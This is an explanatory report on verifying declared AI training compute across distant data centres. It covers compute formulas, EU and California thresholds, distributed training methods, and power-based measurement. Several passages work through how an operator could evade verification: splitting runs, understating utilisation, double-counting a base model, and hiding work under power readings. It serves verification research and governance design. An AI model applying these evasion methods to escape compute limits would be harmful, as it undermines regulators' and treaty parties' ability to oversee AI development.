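# Verifying AI training compute and model weights across distant data centres

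## What is claimed, who checks it, and why distance matters

Verifying AI training means checking what a developer or government reports about how much computation it used to train a model, where and when the training ran, and what model resulted. The European Union and California both attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and proposals for international limits on AI often use the same measure. The party bound by the rule usually supplies the figure, and research on how others could check it is new. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, counted only a handful of papers on the subject between 2023 and 2025, and found that many of the technologies involved still had to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat.

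Computation is easier to check than a model's behaviour or its dangers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out in *Verification of Frontier AI* that even developers cannot reliably establish many properties of their own models, because the tools for reading a model's inner workings are too weak. Large-scale training, however, needs physical chips in large buildings, which an outsider can count and measure. A single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so the supply starts in few places. Still, a compute figure does not measure danger. Baker and colleagues state that a verifier could prove that a model took fewer than some number of operations and still not know whether the rule served its purpose.

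### One training run, three sites

Suppose a developer declares a language model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. California's frontier AI law, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The weights start out more or less random. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. It repeats this many thousands of times.

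A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations for the run. This total is the training compute, which engineers usually give in FLOP (floating-point operations). The run uses AI chips, which are processors that do very many multiplications and additions at once. The chips sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and network links.

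The developer splits the work equally among three data centres in three countries, so each does 1.2 × 10^25 operations. At an assumed rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one chip would take about 950 years to do one site's share, and about 3,900 chips would take 90 days. Each site processes its own part of every batch and sends its results to the other two, so that all three keep working on the same model.

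Under a hypothetical agreement, any run above 2 × 10^25 operations needs approval from the other parties. The whole run is 80% over this limit, but no single site reaches it. Even an inspector who saw everything at one data centre would find nothing that needed approval.

A developer that wanted to avoid asking would have to conceal at least 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or 44% of the run. Leaving one site out of the report would not be enough, since the other two add up to 2.4 × 10^25. The developer would have to hide one site and a third of another, or claim that the model was trained on 8.3 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Fairly crude measurements might expose a lie that large. For a run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a developer would have to hide only 5%, which is much harder to catch.

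The developer in this example is the operator, the party that runs the data centres and makes the claim. The verifier checks the claim without taking the operator's word for it. Many papers call the operator the "prover", a word that Baker and colleagues borrow from computer security. The operator may be a company or a state, and the verifier may be a regulator, a rival government or an international agency. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks many states as a third party.

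The declaration is the operator's statement of what ran, where, when and with what result. Baker and colleagues would have organisations declare the large collections of chips they own and what they use them for. A declaration of use would include the weights, training data, training code, intermediate results and figures on how heavily the chips were used. These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues assume that the verifier checks them through technology that keeps them confidential. The locations and numbers of chips are less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues note that the two Cold War powers told each other where their nuclear bases were.

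### Four questions about one declaration

Whether the declaration is true is too broad a question to test, so it must be split into four narrower ones. A dishonest operator could fail any one of them and still pass the other three.

1. Did the declared work run? The operator might have used one site for three weeks to train something else, and invented records to fill the gap.
2. Does the work add up to the declared compute? Three genuine site records can still give a false total, if the sites count operations by different rules or if two of them list the same batch.
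3. Are these the weights that the work produced? The operator might hand over a weaker model from another run, or go on training after the point at which the declaration ends.
4. Was anything left out? Chips at a declared site might spend their nights on a second model, or there might be a fourth site. A declaration that omits no computation, chips or sites has the property of completeness.

Evidence on one question often has little bearing on the others. If the verifier finds identical weights at all three sites, it knows that the sites hold the same model, but not how many tokens it was trained on. An electricity meter gives some idea of how much work the chips did, but almost none of which model they were working on.

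The four questions closely resemble the subgoals in Baker and colleagues' framework, but that framework divides the problem mainly between declared and undeclared uses of computing. One subgoal for declared uses is to confirm that the operator really did the work it describes. This covers both the running of the work and the origin of the weights, because Baker and colleagues regard a description of a training run as a description of how a model came about. That is logically right, but it is practical to keep the two apart because checking them requires different instruments. Another subgoal for declared uses is to confirm that the models, data and code obey the rules, for instance that the training data contain no forbidden biological sequences. Most of this subgoal goes beyond verifying compute and weights.

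For undeclared compute, Baker and colleagues distinguish hidden work on known chips from hidden chips, and both are questions of completeness. The adding-up question matters most for hidden work on known chips, where the verifier compares what the chips could have done with what the operator says they did and looks for a surplus.

This kind of breakdown also shows how strong a whole scheme is, because an operator who means to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If a verifier would catch false records, a false total or substituted weights 95% of the time but a hidden site only 30% of the time, the scheme as a whole would catch such an operator about 30% of the time. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat can combine small violations, with a little undeclared work at known sites and a little more at a hidden one. They suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for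 each subgoal. In the example, the verifier would then investigate any unexplained 10^25 operations at the known sites, and any hidden site capable of that many, instead of waiting for evidence of 2 × 10^25 in one place.

### What distance adds

Baker and colleagues count thousands of high-end chips as a single large cluster, even when they are spread over many locations, as long as one entity controls them. They do so because separate data centres can cooperate on training one model, as the three sites do here. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in such distributed training will let many data centres act in effect as one, and that sites with around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. The sites in the example are slightly smaller.

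Scher and Thiergart expect that without restrictions most large runs would stay in a few large data centres. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. In its *Summary* of their work, MIRI says that if verifiers watch only the large data centres, cheats have a reason to distribute their runs across many small ones. Verifiers' own checks may therefore help to cause split runs, so they cannot treat such runs as an oddity.

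At a single site, one team can count the chips, read the meters and collect the records in one visit. With three sites, the team has to visit at different times, and between visits the operator could move chips or present one site's records again as another's. Sending three teams on the same day would prevent this but cost more. Each team would also see only a third of the run, so someone would have to combine their findings.

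Combining evidence from different sites is difficult because the sites are rarely alike. One may have newer chips that do more operations for the same electricity, so equal power readings would not mean equal work. Each meter also has its own error. Different chips can round the same calculation differently, so a small mismatch between two sites' results does not prove fraud.

The three sites exchange results at every training step, so whatever one sends, the other two should receive moments later. This could help the verifier a good deal, because a forged record at one site would have to match the records at both of the others. But the comparison only works if the sites' clocks agree. If a step takes ten seconds, a clock that is a minute off shifts a site's record by six steps, and this innocent fault can look like a missing piece of the run.

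The results also travel over networks that the operator or its contractor controls. A verifier who receives what are supposed to be another site's weights over such a link knows only that the operator delivered them, not where they came from.

Each of the three countries also has its own legal system. If one government refuses entry, inspectors can confirm at most 2.4 × 10^25 of the declared operations, and the reasons for refusal may be unrelated to the operator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions that developers can also create this kind of problem deliberately, by renting data centres in another jurisdiction to escape checks that rely on the location of hardware or on tracing its shipment.

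Renting also makes it harder to tell who is to blame for a violation. The example has one operator, but a real developer may rent from a different cloud company at each site, and the customer, the cloud company or the host state could be at fault. Baker and colleagues propose using reporting duties to assign blame. A cloud company or host government should notice a violation at its own sites or in its own territory before an international verifier does, so its failure to report would suggest complicity. That inference seems fair only where the company or government can see enough of the customer's work to notice a violation.

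### Who needs such checks

The European Union has the lowest of the thresholds now in force. *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The example is well above that threshold, and so is even one site's share. The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* confirms that the rules for the largest general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

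The threshold may change, since the Commission has the power to amend it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold. The Commission had not committed to an update.

California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26 operations, nearly three times the example. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial changes, so a model can cross the line after its release. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that companies are trusted under the law to design and disclose their own safety practices, while government bodies verify what they say, and that the law has inspired similar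 frameworks in New York and Illinois.

So far there is little to verify about compute, because the report that SB 53 requires with each new frontier model does not have to include a compute figure. It covers such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and for the largest developers a summary of risk assessments. That could change, as the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, including whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by the governor recommended that developers disclose the computing they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, but the recommendation is not binding.

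The US federal government also had a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Treaty proposals make the heaviest demands on verification. Scher and Thiergart examine how states could confirm that nobody is conducting a training run above an agreed size. They chose this goal to show the range of methods and do not present it as the ideal rule. They assume that the operator is trying to cheat and may be a state, with a state's money and intelligence services. MIRI says some of the resulting tools would be overkill for a domestic regulator, because the companies it oversees are generally less hostile and less willing to break the law.

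## What a compute figure counts and how figures from several sites add up

The operator declares 3.6 × 10^25 operations across the three data centres. No instrument displays this total, so someone has to calculate it, either from the model or from the chips. The two calculations can give different totals even when everyone is honest, so a gap between them does not by itself prove that anyone lied.

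### From the model and from the chips

For every token, the model multiplies each of its weights by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, at about twice that cost. These add up to the six operations per weight per token in the rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

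Here C is the training compute, P the number of weights and D the number of tokens. C is 3.6 × 10^25 for the example run.

The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to others in the text. The omitted part grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a more detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and the detailed count 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Meta used mostly passages of around 8,000 tokens, and the gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

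Sparse models can cause a much larger mistake. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights, and only those belong in the formula. If the example's model used a tenth of its weights for each token, the run would have taken 3.6 × 10^24 operations. A verifier who knew only the size of the model would overestimate the compute tenfold.

Counting from the chips uses four quantities:

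C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip, and U the utilisation, which is the share of the peak that the workload achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or for the results of earlier calculations. Suppose each site has 10,000 chips, instead of the 3,900 assumed earlier, and each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second, which is close to the peak of Nvidia's H100 for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a site performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second and needs 3 million seconds, or about 35 days, to complete its 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

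A verifier can count the chips, look up their peak rate and count the days, but utilisation is harder to establish. At 35% utilisation, the same chips would do 1.05 × 10^25 operations in the same 35 days, and at 45% they would do 1.35 × 10^25. The total for the three sites would therefore be between 3.15 and 4.05 × 10^25. For a run of 2.1 × 10^25, the same uncertainty gives a range of 1.84 to 2.36 × 10^25, which includes the hypothetical treaty limit of 2 × 10^25.

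Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation in language model training at 20% to 60%. If the verifier knew nothing more about utilisation, it could only place the three sites' total between 1.8 and 5.4 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission (2025) faced the same uncertainty in a worked example in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It took the chip-hours from the developer's published description, assumed 50% utilisation, and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Assuming 20% would have given 2.6 × 10^23.

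An operator can also exploit this uncertainty. If it declares 35% utilisation when the chips ran at 40%, it hides 1.5 × 10^24 operations at each site. To detect this, the verifier would need to know what utilisation this workload could have reached on these chips, and Baker and colleagues list making that estimate as an open research problem.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both calculations so that a regulator can compare them. The comparison is a real cross-check only if the utilisation figure comes from the hardware, for instance from the chips' own counters or their electricity use. Engineers commonly derive utilisation from the model instead, by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the number of weights and dividing by the combined peak rate of the chips. If the operator puts that value of U into the second formula, the chips and the time cancel out,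 leaving 6 × P × D. The two totals then agree even if the number of tokens is false.

### Why honest figures differ

Erben and colleagues compared the two calculations for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Some of the difference comes from work the chips do that the model formula does not count.

Recomputation is one example. Training produces intermediate results, called activations, during the forward pass through the model and needs them again during the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so the software may discard them and calculate them again. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform eight operations per weight per token instead of six, and the total for the example's run rises from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission allows developers to leave out this extra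 work, but a counter on the chip would include it.

Chips also repeat work after a breakdown. The software goes back to the last checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state saved during training, and reruns the lost steps. If every site lost an hour a day this way, about 4% of the chips' work would not contribute to the final model. The loss can be smaller in practice. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that breakdowns about every three hours lowered utilisation in the training of Llama 3 by only about 1%.

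Assuming the wrong number format can make the chip calculation wrong by a factor of two. Most AI chips do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues count an operation the same in every format, so the calculation has to use the chip's peak rate for the format the operator trained in. If the operator trained in 8-bit and the verifier assumed 16-bit, the verifier would calculate about half the true total at the same utilisation.

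Reinforcement learning causes a different kind of gap. The model makes its own attempts at a task and learns from a score for each, and the attempts can take far more compute than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose a move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have captured roughly 0.2% of the compute. The ratio has not been as extreme for language models, but Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, to improve the model's reasoning.

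### What the European rules count

The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, but it bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which the Commission has not adopted. They would count a computation if it directly changes the final model's weights, or if it produces training material that depends on the current state of the model. The two approaches often agree, but not always:

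| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts it, including discarded samples | Leave it out if other models could reuse the data |
| Merging separately trained models | Counts the training of all of them | Count the training of all, but any shared base only once |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | Counts the training of all of them | Count only the model with the most compute |
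| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train another model | Leaves it out | Leave it out, but count the teacher's work for the new model if no other model could use it |
| Failed experiments | Leaves them out | Leave them out |

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, can raise the total substantially. Suppose that 1 trillion of the example's 15 trillion tokens are synthetic, that a model of the same size wrote them, and that the operator kept one sample in ten. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so writing all 10 trillion tokens took 8 × 10^24 operations. The declared total would be 4.4 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule and could stay at 3.6 × 10^25 under the narrower test. Erben and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell from a dataset which parts a model wrote, or which model wrote them. They also acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic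 data generation among the things to count.

They would also excuse developers from tracking minor items in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator has asked about them. They reason that regulatory thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so even a doubling matters little. This is reasonable for a regulator who wants to find the largest models, but it would be dangerous under a treaty with a hard limit, because an operator could report a run slightly over the limit as slightly under it.

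The Commission also allows a margin of error. Developers may use any method that in their best judgement gets within 30% of the reported figure, provided that they document their assumptions. Some leeway is unavoidable, because they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU threshold of 10^25, which can be before training ends. But with a 30% margin, the true figure behind a report of 3.6 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, and a report between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25 does not show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

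Erben and colleagues propose averaging the two calculations to narrow the error. Their main text recommends the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean. The choice hardly matters, because for figures of 3.6 and 5.04 × 10^25 the results are 4.26 and 4.20 × 10^25. It matters more that an operator can lower the average by falsifying one figure. Halving one lowers the geometric mean by 29%. A verifier who suspects cheating learns more from the gap between the two figures, and should ask what explains it.

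According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check reported compute.

### Adding up the sites

Even when all three sites follow the same counting rules, calculating each site's compute separately and adding the results is safer than averaging across sites. Suppose one site has 10,000 older chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations a second, running at 50% utilisation, and another has 10,000 newer chips with a peak of 10^15, running at 30%. Together they do 4.5 × 10^18 operations a second. Multiplying 20,000 chips by the average peak rate and the average utilisation gives 5.2 × 10^18, which is 16% too high. The Commission's method for mixed chips weights the average peak rate by the number of chips of each type, but this doesn't correct the error unless the average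 utilisation also gives more weight to the faster chips.

How the errors add up depends on where they come from. Say that each of the three equal sites has a typical error of 5%, or 0.06 × 10^25 operations. If the errors are independent, one site will often be too high while another is too low, and they partly cancel. The typical error of the sum is then the square root of the sum of the squares:

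√(0.06² + 0.06² + 0.06²) × 10^25 ≈ 0.104 × 10^25

This is about 2.9% of 3.6 × 10^25. The benefit is smaller if the sites did unequal shares of the work. If one site did 70% and the others 15% each, the error would be about 3.7%.

A shared error does not cancel. If the verifier calibrated its meters at all three sites against the same faulty reference, or assumed the same wrong utilisation everywhere, each figure is off by 5% in the same direction, and so is the total. With ten equal sites, independent errors would shrink to 1.6% of the total, while the shared error would stay at 5%. When a run is spread over many sites, the verifier should therefore focus on finding errors that the sites share.

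The difference matters most for small violations. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the measured total for an honest run will exceed the true total by 5% or more about 4% of the time. With a shared error, this will happen about 16% of the time, so an alarm set at 5% would be triggered by roughly one honest operator in six.

None of this applies to deliberate errors. An operator who understates the figure for every site by 5% understates the total by 5%, however many sites there are. If the verifier only checks whether each site's figure is within its own 5% margin, all three sites may pass.

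### How distant sites train one model

In the example so far, the sites exchange results after every training step. For a model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes per number, each site sends about 800 gigabytes per step. If a step takes ten seconds, the site needs a connection of 640 gigabits a second. Companies can build such links between large data centres, but they are expensive.

A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) reduces the traffic by exchanging updates rarely. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the basic procedure. All sites start from the same weights. Each trains its own copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, and then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The sites average these differences:

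Δ = average over all sites of (starting weights − new weights at the site)

The sites use Δ to adjust their common starting weights, and all continue training from the result. Each adjustment also includes part of the adjustments from earlier rounds, which produces a much better model than simply averaging the weights.

In a small test reported in *AutoLoCo* (2026), DiLoCo exchanged updates 100 times in 50,000 steps, or once every 500. At that rate, the example's sites would exchange updates about every 83 minutes, and average traffic would fall to about 1.3 gigabits a second. However, the verifier would have less evidence, because a 35-day run would have about 600 exchanges to compare between sites instead of 300,000.

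Later versions relax the procedure further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces at different times, so the connection never carries all of it at once, and the sites keep training during the transfer. In Decoupled DiLoCo, no site waits for the others. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips have reported, gives more weight to those that processed more text, and sends back the result. A group that reports too late misses that round, and the next version of the shared weights overwrites the group's own weights. The group's chips did the computation, but it is doubtful whether that work contributed anything to the model.

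The evidence that such methods produce good models is solid but comes from small runs. Douillard and colleagues used eight separate groups of chips to train models of up to 9 billion weights that performed as well as conventionally trained ones. Another test trained a model with 5 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens and needed about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity. That run took 3 × 10^22 operations by the 6 × P × D formula, so the example is 1,200 times larger. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

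Companies have also trained much larger models across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) names OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, but the distances between the data centres are not public. Training at several sites is therefore already normal at the frontier. The companies may have used fast links and frequent exchanges, though, so these runs are not evidence that DiLoCo works at that scale.

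*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a clear trade-off, in tests over slow connections, between keeping the chips busy and getting a good model. The same chips may therefore show quite different utilisation depending on the training method. In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues with 1.2 million chips, each of which broke down about once a year, their method kept the cluster doing useful work 88% of the time, against 58% for ordinary training. A verifier who estimated compute from only the chips and the dates could be wrong by half.

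One Decoupled DiLoCo training run also combined two types of Google chip, and the slowest groups lagged the fastest by 18%. The sites in one run can therefore have different hardware and complete different numbers of steps. Each group regularly reports how many steps and tokens it has processed, and those records would help a verifier add up the compute from each site, if the verifier had some way to trust them.

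### When several sites are one run

How often sites exchange updates does not clearly separate one training run from several. Sites may exchange updates at every step, every 500 steps, or only once, when the operator merges the finished models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats the last two cases as closely related, because both combine changes learned by separate copies of a model. If a treaty counted sites as one run only when they exchanged updates at least once an hour, operators could avoid the rule by waiting 61 minutes between exchanges.

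It makes more sense to treat several sites as part of one run if the final weights contain updates from all of them, no matter how often the sites communicated or who owns the buildings. The Commission's rules lead to much the same result. They treat everything a developer does to a model from the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, and they add the compute used to produce any weights that the developer merges or takes over. The total in the example is 3.6 × 10^25 whether the three sites exchange updates throughout or merge three finished models at the end.

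The rule that Erben and colleagues suggest for mixture-of-experts models would be easier to abuse. If the operator trained three models separately and then combined them into one such model, only the largest would count, and the total would drop to 1.2 × 10^25, below the treaty limit. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if developers start to exploit it.

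Following the weights also has limits. A model that learns from a teacher model's outputs inherits some of the teacher's abilities but not its weights, so the total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The definition also requires an operator who can account for all the sites. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates many sites, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge. With decentralised training, there may be no one to make a declaration.

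A verifier also has to keep totals for models separate from totals for chips. Suppose an operator trains a base model with 3 × 10^25 operations and then develops it into two products, using another 0.2 × 10^25 operations for each. Each product has a training compute of 3.2 × 10^25 operations, including the base model's training. The two figures add up to 6.4 × 10^25, but the chips performed only 3.4 × 10^25 operations, because the base model was trained once. The verifier needs the total for each model to apply a threshold, and the total for the chips to check whether the declared work accounts for what they could have done. In this example, an operator with a capacity of 6.4 × 10^25 operations could hide almost half of it by counting the base model's training twice.

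Splitting a run also wastes some of the work, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their updates combine less well. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, therefore distinguishes the operations that the chips execute from "local-equivalent" compute, the smaller amount that would achieve the same result at a single site. If the example's sites lost 10% to this effect, they would still execute 3.6 × 10^25 operations, but their local-equivalent compute would be only 3.24 × 10^25. Rahman concludes that developers could get around compute thresholds by splitting runs among clusters too small to require registration, so rules on models need to be paired with cluster registration rules that account for such splitting.

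A threshold has to specify which of the two amounts it limits. Otherwise, an operator whose chips executed 2.1 × 10^25 operations could argue that these were equivalent to only 1.9 × 10^25 local operations and needed no approval. Local-equivalent compute is probably the better guide to what a model can do. But the discount depends on how well a training method works at scales where there is little public evidence, and the operator would know far more about that than the verifier. The EU's threshold refers to the computation used for training, which most naturally means the operations executed, and a verifier might be able to measure those.

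## Measuring computation from electrical power

Every operation a chip executes uses electricity, whether or not the operator declares it. A verifier could therefore clamp a meter around a data centre's power cables, seal it, and take readings that never pass through the operator's chips or software. Researchers call this kind of device an off-chip sensor.

Power readings could help a verifier estimate how much computation ran, which is needed to check a compute figure. They could also help identify the kind of computation, which is needed to find training on chips that supposedly do something else. So far, researchers have been much better at recognising training than at counting operations.

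### Why one power reading fits many amounts of work

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a machine's power with a simple equation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the electricity that goes into anything except arithmetic, such as cooling and the current that leaks through idle circuits. If the energy per operation and the overhead were fixed, the verifier could calculate the number of operations from a month of power readings. But the operator can change both, and the meter shows only the total, so a machine that does many low-energy operations can draw the same power as one that does a few high-energy operations.

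The number format has the largest effect on energy per operation. On an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, Kimpson and colleagues found that energy per operation varied by a factor of about 13.5 between formats. The values being processed also affect energy use, because circuits use energy when bits switch between 0 and 1. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100 and saw power vary by up to 67%, depending on their values. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites another experiment in which power changed by almost 40% while the running time stayed the same. A verifier who assumed a fixed energy per operation would have concluded that one run did far more work than the other.

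Operators also choose their chips' clock speed. A higher clock speed needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation grows with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, but they could not measure the effect because their computing service did not let them set the clock speed. Honest operators routinely adjust such settings. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), lowering each chip's power from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced its performance by only 5%, so the chips used about 12% less energy for the same work.

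Better sensors and longer measurement would not remove this ambiguity, because the true power itself fits many different amounts of work. They would only reduce sensor error. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the built-in power sensors of A100 and H100 chips sample only a quarter of the running time, and that the chip's power can be very different during the rest. An external meter avoids that fault, and random errors tend to average out over weeks of readings. Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter in all their calculations, so the limits they derive would remain even with one.

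### How much hidden work fits under a reading

They also assume that the declared work really ran, which the verifier has to check by other means. The remaining task is to find how much extra work the operator could have run before the power reading became suspiciously high.

For example, a verifier watches one chip for 1,000 seconds. The chip can do at most 10^17 operations in that time, and the operator declares 4 × 10^16, or 40% of capacity. The verifier knows only that a declared operation takes between 1 and 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that overhead is between 60 and 70 watts. An honest run could use up to 80,000 joules for the declared work and 70,000 for overhead, so the verifier can't object to any total up to 150,000 joules.

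A cheating operator does the declared work at 1 picojoule per operation and keeps the overhead at 60 watts, which uses only 100,000 joules. The other 50,000 joules are left for hidden work. If hidden operations also use 1 picojoule each, it can run 5 × 10^16 of them, which is more operations than it declared.

The chip's capacity also limits the hidden work. Here the chip has capacity for another 6 × 10^16 operations, so energy is the tighter limit. If the operator had declared 8 × 10^16 operations, the energy budget would have allowed 9 × 10^16 hidden operations, but the chip would have had capacity for only 2 × 10^16.

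Kimpson and colleagues use β for the largest hidden computation that the verifier cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at its peak rate in the declared number format. In the illustration, β is 0.5 when the operator declares 40% of capacity and 0.2 when it declares 80%. The general formula takes the smaller of the two limits:

energy limit = U × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + s

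capacity limit = (1 − U) × g

U is the declared utilisation, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest possible energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation. The term s is the leeway in the overhead, converted into operations and divided by the machine's capacity. The factor g is how many times faster the chip works in the hidden work's number format than in the declared work's.

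As the operator declares more work, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls. The operator can hide the most work where the two limits meet. In the illustration, this happens at a declared utilisation of 45%, where β is 0.55. The operator decides how much to declare, so the verifier should plan for this worst case. β can exceed 1. If an operator declares 16-bit work on an A100 and hides 8-bit work, g is 2, and the operator could in principle hide more operations than the whole machine could do at 16 bits.

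### What the A100 measurements showed

Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 to get values for the formula, assuming that the verifier had already confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. A declared operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, the overhead varied over a range of about 41 watts, and a hidden 8-bit operation took as little as 0.51 picojoules. With these values, β is 1.16 at worst, when the operator declares 42% of the machine's capacity.

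This is an upper limit that perhaps no real machine reaches, because the operator would have to minimise the energy used by the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead at the same time. The researchers therefore also tested schedules that a chip could run. On a second A100, they compared an honest run with a cheating run that did the same declared work. The cheating run also did hidden operations equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, almost twice as many as the declared ones, but its total energy was still within the honest run's normal variation. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

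Each of the three sites in the running example could do 3 × 10^25 operations in 35 days at its peak rate, and declares 1.2 × 10^25. If the A100 results carried over to the sites' chips, each site could hide work equal to 0.41 of its peak capacity, or another 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The hidden work at all three sites would then equal the declared run. This comparison is rough because declared work took up about 22% of the chip's capacity in the A100 cheating run, but takes up 40% at the sites.

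The verifier can reduce β by finding out more about the machine or by making assumptions about the hidden work. The researchers add these restrictions one after another, so each row of the table also includes the ones above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The total power and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work takes, within a small margin | 0.34 |
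| That hidden operations cost as much energy as those in a measured piece of a language model | 0.071 |
| That the chip stayed in its working state throughout, with no time cold and unused | 0.059 |

To learn how much energy the declared work takes, the verifier would re-run it on its own chips. This helps only if the verifier also knows the clock speed the operator used, because a different speed changes the energy per operation. If the verifier doesn't know the speed, β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but they say no method is ready for use. The 0.34 figure also holds only if the verifier's chips need almost the same energy as the operator's. For chips from different manufacturers, the researchers put β at about 0.54.

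The assumption about hidden operations makes a large difference because the operations that used the least energy in the tests only multiplied zeros, which achieves nothing. When the researchers ran part of a real language model on real text, each operation used at least 2.5 picojoules, about five times as much. It is reasonable to expect useful hidden work to use more energy than multiplying zeros, but the researchers measured only two versions of the language model workload and do not claim that all useful work uses at least 2.5 picojoules per operation.

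Even with this assumption, the formula gives a β of about 0.4 if the verifier cannot re-run the declared work. On a chip that the operator declares idle, β would be about 0.05, because there would be no declared work to mask hidden work. Power readings therefore seem better suited to finding hidden work on chips declared idle than on busy ones.

At the tightest value, 0.059, the three sites could hide about 0.5 × 10^25 operations between them, roughly a quarter of the hypothetical treaty limit. That bound would be useful to a verifier, but it depends on every condition in the table and on measurements of one chip model. Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the chip's built-in energy counter. An external meter would include power lost in conversion and cooling, which would make the overhead less certain. They have no formula yet for a building full of chips, where the operator can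 also choose which chips do the declared work. The hidden work, like any deliberate error, would not cancel out across sites.

### Telling training from other work

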